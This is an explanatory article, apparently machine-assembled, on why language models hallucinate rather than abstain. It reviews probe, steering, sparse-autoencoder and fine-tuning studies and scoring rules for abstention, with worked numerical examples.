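# Can steering, fine-tuning or gating make a language model abstain when it does not know?

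## What the gap is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in small pieces, choosing each piece according to what is likely to follow the text so far. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of writing, and in the process it absorbs a great many facts: capital cities, dates of battles, the careers of footballers. The supply is finite. When a user asks about something outside it, the model can decline to give an answer, for instance with "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Very often it instead produces a confident false answer, a hallucination. (A safety refusal is a different thing: there a model declines a request because the request is harmful. Much of the literature uses "refusal" for both.)

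Language models hallucinate even though they contain information about the limits of their knowledge, at least for questions about named people and places. Researchers who inspect the numbers a model computes while processing a question can often tell, before the first word of the answer, whether the name in the question is familiar to the model. Yet the model still answers when the name is unfamiliar. Engineers hope to close this gap between the information in a model and the answer it gives.

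### From a prompt to an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then processes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of a layer (attention) carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and another part (the multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. The numbers computed in this process are the model's activations. They change with every prompt, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training. For example, the 11-billion-parameter version of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, has 50 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

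Information flows only forwards through the text, so the last position of the prompt is the first that can combine information from the whole question. The model uses the final vector at that position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next. Engineers call the initial pass over the whole prompt the prefill. Measurements of the activations during prefill are available before any of the answer exists.

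A language model computes next-token probabilities the same way for an invented name as for a famous one, and it doesn't stop when it lacks a fact. It outputs "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely at that point, so it has to learn to abstain in addition to learning facts.

### Probes, directions and AUROC

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe. A researcher collects prompts of two kinds, say questions about famous people and questions about invented ones, and records the residual stream vector *h* for each prompt at one layer and one position. The researcher then fits a weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a value between 0 and 1, written σ(*w* · *h* + *b*). One can read that value as an estimated probability that the name is famous. Fitting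 a probe does not change the language model.

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The simplest way to compute one is the difference in means, which is the average of *h* over the famous names minus its average over the unfamiliar ones. A researcher can read with a direction, by measuring how far a new activation vector points along it, or write with it, by adding some multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs. Writing in this sense is called steering. The two uses are easily confused, and a good part of the disagreement in this field is about whether a direction that works for reading will also work for writing.

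Probes and directions both produce scores, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises how well a score separates two groups. For famous and invented names, AUROC is the share of all possible pairs, one name of each kind, in which the famous name gets the higher score, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With 42 names of each kind there are 1,764 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.99 means that about 18 are in the wrong order. AUROC measures only ranking, so someone still has to choose a cut-off, and a bad one can cause many needless abstentions even when the detector is excellent.

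### The Bielik study

Brzezinka (July 2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both sides of the gap on the same set of names. The study tested four Bielik models, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on the names of 42 famous Polish athletes such as Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones with plausible Polish names like "Roman Lewandowicz". Each name went into the same Polish prompt, "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence" in translation. Brzezinka took the activations at the last token of the prompt rather than at the name, because a rare string of letters can disturb the activations at its own position whether or not the model knows of the person.

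Linear probes separated the famous athletes from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in all four models, including the smallest. These scores could reflect overfitting, because the comparison has only 84 names and between 1,536 and 4,096 activations for each, enough for a linear rule to fit practically any labelling, even a random one. Brzezinka therefore scored each name with a probe fitted without it, and also repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer, 1,000 times with shuffled labels. In 95% of the shuffled runs, the AUROC stayed below about 0.72 to 0.74. When half of the names were used to choose the layer and the other half to test it, the probes still averaged 0.98 to 0.99.

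The probes do pick up odd-looking names to some extent. A probe that detected only familiarity should confuse obscure athletes with invented ones, yet the probes told those two groups apart at 0.82 to 0.91. But they also told famous athletes from obscure ones at 0.998 or better, and all of those athletes are real people with real Polish names, so the probes must be detecting mostly familiarity. Probes for cities, writers and musicians scored 0.99 to 1.00 on famous against invented names. Simple statistics of how concentrated the activity is did nearly as well, and they need no labelled examples.

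Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete from each model, 2,520 in all, and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify them as direct assertions, refusals or hedges. Two thirds of the answers (1,680) concerned athletes whom the models almost certainly could not describe, yet only 2 of the 2,520 were refusals and 1 was a hedge. Both refusals came from the largest model.

The prompt is partly responsible, because it requires a one-sentence answer and a model trained to follow instructions will tend to give one. Brzezinka did not test a prompt that invited Bielik to admit ignorance, and such an invitation can greatly increase abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that already stated a scoring rule. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain"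 raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. We therefore should not treat 2 in 2,520 as a fixed property of Bielik.

The same prompts did not stop Gemma-4-12B, a Google model about the size of the largest Bielik, from abstaining. It refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. That makes at least 295 refusals in 630 answers, compared with 2 for the 11-billion-parameter Bielik. The counting was cruder for Gemma (a search for marker phrases instead of an audit by a language model), but no plausible miscount would explain so large a difference. Gemma's internal signal was less clear than that of any Bielik model, with its probes averaging 0.91 across the four kinds of name. The difference between the two models therefore arises between the signal and the answer, and Brzezinka attributes it to tuning. The gap is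 not inevitable in a model of this size, although a smaller Gemma-4 model did not refuse consistently for any athlete.

Gemma's self-knowledge is also imperfect. Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), collected 1,600 answers per model on a new set of Polish names. Gemma-4-12B refused in 52 to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, and in 3% of its answers about cities. It seems to refuse biographical questions more often in general, in addition to any effect of familiarity. That tendency alone cannot explain the athlete result, because all three groups there were people and the refusals were still mostly about the unfamiliar ones.

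The follow-up found no refusals from Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B (another Polish-adapted model) or the multilingual Qwen3-14B. These counts also rely on marker phrases and may miss a refusal or two, but they suggest that the gap is not limited to one Polish model family. The gap also appears in models that answer questions about images. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that these models' deeper layers clearly separate answerable from unanswerable questions, but their answers do not reflect the difference.

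### Measuring abstention

Counting abstentions alone cannot distinguish a good remedy from a bad one, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would score highest. Four quantities together give a fair picture, and a made-up example shows how they relate. Suppose a model must answer 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After some remedy, it abstains on 30 of the 40 questions it got wrong and 10 of the 60 it got right.

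Abstention on unknown questions is then 30 out of 40, or 75%. Over-abstention, meaning abstention on questions the model would have answered correctly, is 10 out of 60, or 17%. Coverage, the share of all questions the model still answers, is 60%. Accuracy among answered questions rises from 60% to 83%, because 50 of the 60 remaining answers are right. Abstaining on a random half of the questions would leave this accuracy at 60%, so it is a quick check on whether the model abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

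Each quantity depends on decisions that papers make differently, including which questions count as unknown. Questions about invented people are unknown by construction, because there are no facts about them to know, and *PhantomBench* (2026) offers evidence that a model's behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. The alternative is to test the model. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) counts a fact as unknown only if a model gave no correct answer in eight attempts. Testing can also identify forgotten facts about well-known things, which invented names cannot cover.

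Over-abstention is the hardest of the four to define. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts every abstention on an answerable question, including those where the model would have been wrong. The narrower definition above counts only the correct answers lost to a remedy, but it requires an extra run in which the model has to answer everything. Gemma's 7 refusals on famous athletes are all errors under the survey's formula. But some may well have been good judgement, since many of these athletes are famous mainly in Poland, and a strict grader passed all five of Gemma's answers for only 7 of the 42 athletes.

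Recognising an abstention takes care. In the Bielik study, an early search for six marker phrases missed both real refusals, and its only match was a song title. Moon compared graders with hand-checked labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with 97% of the labels, and a rule-based phrase matcher agreed with 84%. Small differences in abstention rates between papers that use different graders therefore mean little.

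### When answering pays

The four quantities pull against one another, and to trade them off one has to put a price on a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a simple scheme: a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and an abstention earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer would be right, the expected score from answering is

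*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score only when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, that is, when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With *L* = 1, the threshold is 1/2. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. With *L* = 3, the threshold rises to 3/4, and the same model would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Here are the made-up model's results on its 100 questions under four policies.

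| Policy | Abstention on unknown questions | Over-abstention | Coverage | Accuracy among answered | Total score, *L* = 1 | Total score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 20 | −60 |
| Abstain at random on half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 | −30 |
| Abstain on 30 wrong and 10 right answers | 75% | 17% | 60% | 83% | 40 | 20 |
| Always abstain | 100% | 100% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |

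Random abstention lowers the score at *L* = 1 and raises it at *L* = 3, without changing how well the model chooses when to abstain. A higher score under a heavy penalty is therefore weak evidence that a remedy helps the model distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't.

Moon credits the optimal form of this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on recognition error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, cites exams that penalise wrong answers, such as India's JEE and the American SAT in earlier years. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Most tests of language models set *L* to 0, which makes the threshold 0 too, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues describe how o4-mini, an OpenAI model, answered almost every question in a factual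 test called SimpleQA and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it abstained. Developers who use such scores to choose between models therefore favour models that guess.

Stating the penalty in the prompt has limited benefit. Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025. All four earned between 0.14 and 0.46 points per question at *L* = 1, but they scored below zero at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, worse than if they had abstained on every question. They did abstain more as the penalty rose. But when Moon offered smaller open models "I abstain" as a reply, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered their abstention rate by less than one percentage point. These models abstained on about 91% of the questions, although they got 35 to 61% right when made to answer, so they lost many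 correct answers by abstaining.

The rule needs *p* but cannot supply it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the same rule on a different scale, points out that the rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model knows its true chance of success. The familiarity signal is an obvious candidate for estimating *p*, but it is imperfect because the Bielik activations were a much poorer guide to whether an answer about a famous athlete would be right.

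### Three remedies and a doubt

Brzezinka thought closing the gap looked "less like a research puzzle and more like unfinished engineering", and named three ways to do it. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), it raised abstention from 132 to 316 out of 400 questions about unfamiliar entities. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, for example by rewarding answers and abstentions with a fixed penalty *L*. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this approach as fixing one trade-off between accuracy and coverage per trained model. Gating does not change the model. It reads a score during prefill, and an outside rule determines whether to answer, abstain or look the matter up. Sceptics object that a probe shows only that information is present in the activations,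 not that the model's answer depends on it or that anyone can use it to control the answer.

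## The case for steering the model's activations

Steering partly answers the sceptics' objection to probes, because if changing the activations changes the answers, some later part of the model must respond to the change. Supporters of steering conclude from such experiments that familiarity and confidence already influence whether a model abstains, and that engineers can strengthen this influence without retraining. The first claim has good support, at least for models trained to abstain. As for the second, steering can produce many more abstentions, but in the most thorough experiment so far, those abstentions replaced right answers about as often as wrong ones.

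### How to add a vector

To steer a model towards abstention, a researcher first collects two sets of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in familiarity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), for example, took ordinary questions, such as who wrote a famous novel, and replaced each real name with an invented one. The researcher then computes the mean activation for each set at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one mean from the other to get the steering vector. Any other difference between the sets would end up in that vector.

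Suppose that the residual stream had two numbers at each position instead of thousands. If the average is (6, 2) for unfamiliar names and (2, 5) for familiar ones, the difference is (4, −3), which points from familiar to unfamiliar. Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5, and dividing by the length gives a direction *r* = (0.8, −0.6) of length 1. When the model later processes a new prompt, the software intervenes at the chosen layer and replaces the vector *h* with

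*h′* = *h* + *α* *r*,

where *α* sets the strength. With *α* = 10, the vector (3, 4) becomes (11, −2). A probe that reads along *r* would have scored the old vector at 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and it scores the new one at 0.8 × 11 + 0.6 × 2 = 10. The reading rises by exactly *α*, and the part of *h* at right angles to *r* stays the same. The later layers then process the altered vector like any other. A negative *α* pushes the other way, towards familiarity.

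The researcher has to choose the layer, the positions and the strength by trial. Middle layers usually work best, and strong interventions in early layers tend to garble the text. Papers often give the strength as a percentage of the length of the residual stream vector, and in the experiments below it ranges from 1.5% to about 200%. The addition takes almost no computing time, and an engineer can change *α* from one request to the next. But steering requires access to the activations, so outside researchers can steer only models with public weights.

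Gemma-4-12B is a good first test because it already abstains on many unfamiliar names. Brzezinka added a familiarity direction to its activations at a single layer. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised abstention on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered abstention on unknown ones from 73% to 0%. In both cases, the abstention rate changed steadily as the steering got stronger.

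Even before any steering, a familiarity score taken from Gemma's activations was generally lower for the seven famous athletes on whom the model abstained than for the other 35 (AUROC 0.955). Seven cases are few, but this is what one would expect if familiarity influences the decision to abstain. Among obscure and invented athletes, the same score predicted abstention hardly better than chance (AUROC about 0.6), so something else must determine whether the model abstains on them.

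The 100% figure also illustrates a basic limitation. The vector is the same for every prompt, so it pushes the model toward abstaining equally hard for famous and invented names, and adding enough of it will make the model abstain on everything. Any remaining ability to tell the two apart has to come from differences already in the activations.

### Features for known and unknown names

A difference in means can mix several properties that happen to vary together. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for something cleaner with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns the vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers and sets each number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.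 Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each surviving number *aⱼ* by a fixed direction *dⱼ* and adds up the results:

*x* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

where *b* is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty for every nonzero *aⱼ*. The penalty is the reason for using the method, because an entry that is active only rarely often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers call these entries features. The reconstruction is a sum, so raising one feature's value by *α* is the same as adding *α* *dⱼ* to the residual stream. One can therefore steer with a feature exactly as with a difference in means.

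Ferrando and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, which have a public collection of sparse autoencoders. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model about their attributes, such as a film's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Some of these labels are wrong, since a model can guess a city's country or fail to recall a particular fact about a familiar singer.

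They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A high score for films alone might reflect something about film titles, so they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random text. The best features were in the middle layers.

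In the smaller Gemma, the selected known-entity feature is active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the selected unknown-entity feature is active on the made-up "20 Angry Men". The unknown-entity feature is also active on "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, and on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and the known-entity feature on 6%. Both features therefore tend to respond correctly, but the unknown-entity feature was inactive on almost half of the songs, even though the model had probably never seen them.

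*Does the Model Use the Feature?* retested the two features on 800 held-out entities and reported an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature. Both are well below the 0.99 of the Bielik probes, but the comparison is loose because a probe combines thousands of activations and the Bielik study used famous and invented names. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between the features and the probability of the token, which suggests that the features do not just mark improbable tokens.

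### Steering with the features

For the main experiment, the researchers used the chat versions of the models, which Google had trained partly to decline questions they could not answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and added one feature's direction to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. With the unknown-entity feature, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma abstained on almost all of the questions, compared with 79% in the retest described earlier. The researchers also steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength for comparison.

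Steering with the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, while the steered model gave false details about him. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline a question about a well-known player.

Another experiment tests more directly whether the model uses the direction when it is not being steered. The researchers edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream to remove the part of its output along the unknown-entity direction, so that no layer could write along it. Abstention on unknown entities fell sharply. Adding a large vector may cause effects that never occur in ordinary use, and removing a direction is less open to that objection. However, the edit applies at every layer and every token, so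 it may also disturb other things.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet had chat training, yet their features changed whether the chat model abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training made use of a familiarity signal already in the base model. This fits the earlier contrast between Bielik and Gemma-4-12B.

The study also partly explains how the features work. Each layer of the model has several attention heads, which carry different kinds of information between positions in the text. When Gemma completes a sentence about a known entity, heads in early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Heads in later layers then copy facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads raises the probability of "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his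 teams, and another raises the probability of "NBA".

These fact-fetching heads give more weight to the name when the entity is known. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced that weight even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. For this test, the researchers steered at a quarter of the earlier strength or less and compared each feature with ten random ones. In the smaller Gemma, the known-entity feature had a significantly larger effect than all ten random features, and the unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect than nine. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the top unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect in only one of the ten comparisons, although the second-ranked one did in nine.

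If this account is right, steering towards "unknown" makes "I don't know" more likely and also interferes with retrieving the fact. This interference does no harm when there is no fact to retrieve, but for a known entity it can damage the answer even when steering fails to make the model abstain.

Choosing the steering strength is also difficult in practice, because stronger steering doesn't reliably produce more abstention on a given question. The researchers used a strength of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Their examples for one question, the birthplace of an obscure player named Leo Barnhorst, show how narrow the useful range can be. The unsteered model invented "Berlin, Germany". At strengths of 200 to 400, the steered model declined to answer. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, at 600 it declined again, and at 800 it changed his name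 to "Leo Barnhart" and again called him a soccer player. At 1,200 the reply began with a meaningless fragment of a word.

The results were also weaker in larger models. Steering with the unknown-entity feature had less effect in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which already abstained on most of the unknown entities. In Llama, steering with the known-entity feature did not lower abstention at all. In the small Gemma, the large effect seems to require values that the feature never takes on ordinary prompts. When *Does the Model Use the Feature?* set the feature to a high but natural value at the name, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points. That paper also cites work by Galeone and colleagues in which the direction for detecting invented entities differed from the one for steering refusal.

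### A default that familiarity switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a model with more interpretable features and graphs how those features raised or lowered one another's activity on a particular prompt. Itai and colleagues summarise the result as a refusal circuit that is active by default and that features for known entities suppress.

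The tracing started with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the model is given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a program that predicts text. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. In the chat, features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. The model therefore tends to decline by default, before it has recognised anything in the question.

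When the question is about Michael Jordan instead of Michael Batkin, features connected with Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers switched on the known-answer features for the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty.

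This account is most useful for explaining an ordinary hallucination, in which a familiar name switched off the model's default of declining even though it lacked the particular fact. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without intervention.

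Steering that amplifies the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names would therefore help with Michael Batkin but make the error about Karpathy more likely. To prevent that error, steering would also have to make the model more likely to decline questions about familiar names, including some it would have answered correctly.

The evidence has gaps. The interventions had to be large compared with the features' ordinary values, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not by itself make the model decline the question about Jordan. The traced features are probably only part of the mechanism. It is unclear how many models have such a default. Bielik almost never abstained, so it may have no default for steering to strengthen. Brzezinka's steering experiment does not settle this because it used only Gemma-4-12B.

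### Confidence and the choice to abstain

A model can be familiar with every name in a question and still have little confidence in its answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested whether confidence influences abstention. The researchers turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the factual test mentioned earlier, into multiple-choice questions with one right option and three wrong ones. The experiment had four phases.

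In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, then used 1,000 other questions to rescale it to match the actual rate of right answers as closely as possible. This rescaled probability is the study's main measure of confidence. The researchers also showed each model its answer afterwards and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

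The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. To encourage its use, the prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It lost more right answers than wrong ones, with right answers falling from 637 to 300 and wrong ones from 363 to 134.

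GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, and each 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points. The same relation held in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out. This phase is good evidence for the first claim of the steering case, because the confidence scores came from a prompt that did not mention abstention, so the option to abstain cannot have affected them.

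The third phase was the steering experiment. It used Gemma 3 27B, since steering requires access to the activations. The researchers took activations at the last token of the phase-two prompt, on separate questions, and kept only cases in which Gemma had chosen the right option. For each case they computed a margin,

*m* = (probability of the best real option) − (probability of the abstain option),

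and selected 25 cases with a high margin and 25 with a low one, balanced so that no option number dominated either group. The difference between the two averages was the confidence vector. Because every case was a right answer, the vector cannot simply encode the difference between right and wrong.

They scaled the vector to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector, multiplied it by factors between −2 and 2, and added it while Gemma answered 500 new questions. This intervention was much gentler than that of Ferrando and colleagues, adding at most 6% of the residual stream's length instead of about 200%. A short vector can still push activations beyond their usual range in one direction, so its length alone does not prove that the resulting activations are natural. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards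 low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected its decision about as much as the threshold did. It did not follow the rule exactly. At 80% confidence and a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the rule called for an answer.

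The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the top threshold. An instruction can therefore achieve some of what steering does, but its effect depends heavily on wording.

The verbal ratings added one surprise. They were a poorer guide to whether an answer was right than the probabilities were, and yet they helped to predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers took the probabilities into account. Abstention thus seems to depend on more than one internal estimate, and these estimates need not be accurate. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted confidence fairly well but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. For the probability-based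 confidence, the corresponding figure was 0.62. (The paper gives 0.81 for the same measure where it describes Gemma's calibration, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures below.)

### Did the vector change confidence?

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether steering changed Gemma's confidence or its policy, meaning how readily it abstains at a given level of confidence. They used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the pathways that might produce it. They measured the confidence pathway by the change in the margin *m*. For the policy pathway, they fitted one curve relating confidence to abstention without steering and another with steering, then measured the gap between the curves at each question's confidence.

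The total effect was −0.82 in log-odds per unit of steering strength. The route through confidence accounted for −0.55 (67%) and the route through policy for −0.22 (26%). The remaining direct effect was −0.32, so the three parts add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82. According to the paper, effects on this scale do not add up exactly, so the percentages give the relative importance of the two routes and should not be read as shares of the total.

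A more serious difficulty is that the first route is nearly the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option was more probable than every real option, meaning when *m* was negative. Any vector that changes abstention in this set-up must therefore change *m*. A vector that only made the abstain option's number more likely, and had nothing to do with confidence, could also score well on this route. The actual vector was defined partly by the probability of the abstain option, which averaged 0.12 in the high-margin cases and 0.27 in the low-margin ones.

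Steering also raised the probability of the best real option, as one would expect from a change in confidence. But some of that rise is automatic because the five probabilities must add up to 1, so the 67% is weaker evidence than it looks. The first two phases are stronger evidence that confidence influences abstention, and the third shows that a small vector can change the decision substantially.

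The prompt also matters here, because it offered abstention as a numbered option and recommended it. Moon's experiments showed how large an effect a single line like that can have. Kumaran and colleagues did not test whether the vector would make Gemma write "I don't know" in reply to an open question with no mention of abstaining.

### What the extra answers were worth

The published figures also allow a check on whether steering withholds the right answers or the wrong ones. At the strongest push towards abstention, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the strongest push towards answering, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. Out of 100 questions, that makes 0.335 × 59.2 = 19.8 right answers in the first case and 0.93 × 53.7 = 49.9 in the second. The second setting thus adds 59.5 answers, of which 30.1 are right, or about 51%. (This treats steering as adding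 answers without changing the others, so it is a net figure.)

Under the scoring rule from the previous section, answers with a 51% chance of being right break even at a penalty *L* of 30.1/29.4, or about 1.02.

| Per 100 questions | Answers | Right | Wrong | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 1.2 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards abstention | 33.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 6.2 | 3.4 | −21.2 |
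| Steered towards answering | 93.0 | 49.9 | 43.1 | 6.9 | −1.7 | −79.2 |
| Added answers | 59.5 | 30.1 | 29.4 | 0.7 | −5.2 | −58.1 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the two settings score practically the same. Gemma should give the added answers if the penalty is smaller and withhold them if it is larger. At *L* = 3, withholding them raises the score by 58 points. But Gemma should then withhold its remaining answers too, because their accuracy of 59.2% is below the required 75%, and a program that always abstains would score 0 instead of −21.2. The remaining answers are worth giving only up to a penalty of 0.592/0.408, or about 1.45. Strong steering towards abstention therefore beats both the setting with 93% coverage and always abstaining only in the narrow range of penalties between about 1.02 and 1.45.

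The reason is poor selection. The withheld answers would have been right 51% of the time and the remaining ones were right 59%, a difference of about 9 points. Random abstention would have produced no difference, so the vector did use some information about correctness, but it mostly changed how often Gemma abstained and only slightly changed which questions it abstained on. Gemma's confidence had an AUROC of around 0.6, so much better selection was unlikely.

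But multiple-choice questions about real facts are a hard case for any method of abstention. The model can often eliminate an implausible option or pick the right one on a vague association, and blind guessing alone would get 25% right. Open questions about invented people suit abstention much better. An answer has almost no chance of being right, so withholding it improves the score if wrong answers carry any penalty at all. Steering with familiarity has had its largest effects on these questions.

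A fixed vector raises abstention on famous people as well as unknown ones, which is a problem because real users ask about both. Itai and colleagues also found that it raised abstention on the answerable questions in their test. Gated steering uses a score from the prompt to determine whether to add the vector, and is meant to raise abstention on unknown names but not on famous ones.

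## The case for training abstention into the weights

Gated steering leaves the weights unchanged, so software has to score every request and adjust the activations for as long as the model is in use. Fine-tuning changes the weights once, and the model then runs like any other. Supporters of fine-tuning add that training caused the guessing, so developers should correct it in training. This diagnosis is largely convincing, although it establishes that models have an incentive to guess, not how much that incentive affects them. Fine-tuning can also greatly increase abstention on unknown questions with little harm to a model's other abilities, but the model also gives fewer right answers. On one of its own test sets, a prominent recent method lost nearly one right answer for every unsupported answer it prevented.

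### Why true training text still produces false answers

Pretraining fits a model to a huge body of text, and post-training then uses selected examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages favour guessing, for different reasons.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence it was trained on were true, so false training text cannot be the only cause of false answers. They prove this by comparing writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

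Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones, with |*V*| and |*E*| members. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so one can turn it into a classifier that accepts a text if its probability is above 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. The test for this classifier consists half of texts drawn from the training distribution, which are all valid, and half of false texts picked at random. The theorem relates the model's error rate as a writer to its error rate as a classifier:

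(rate of false texts) ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here *δ* is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions simply by rescaling the probabilities of those texts.

If the classifier accepts a false text, the model generates that text with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, while the text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, which gives the factor of 2. The classifier can also reject valid texts. If these make up a share *s* of the training distribution, they add *s*/2 to the misclassification rate. The model generates texts below the cut-off with a probability of at least *s* − *δ*. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this probability falls on valid texts, because there are only |*V*| of them and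 each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, and the rest falls on false texts.

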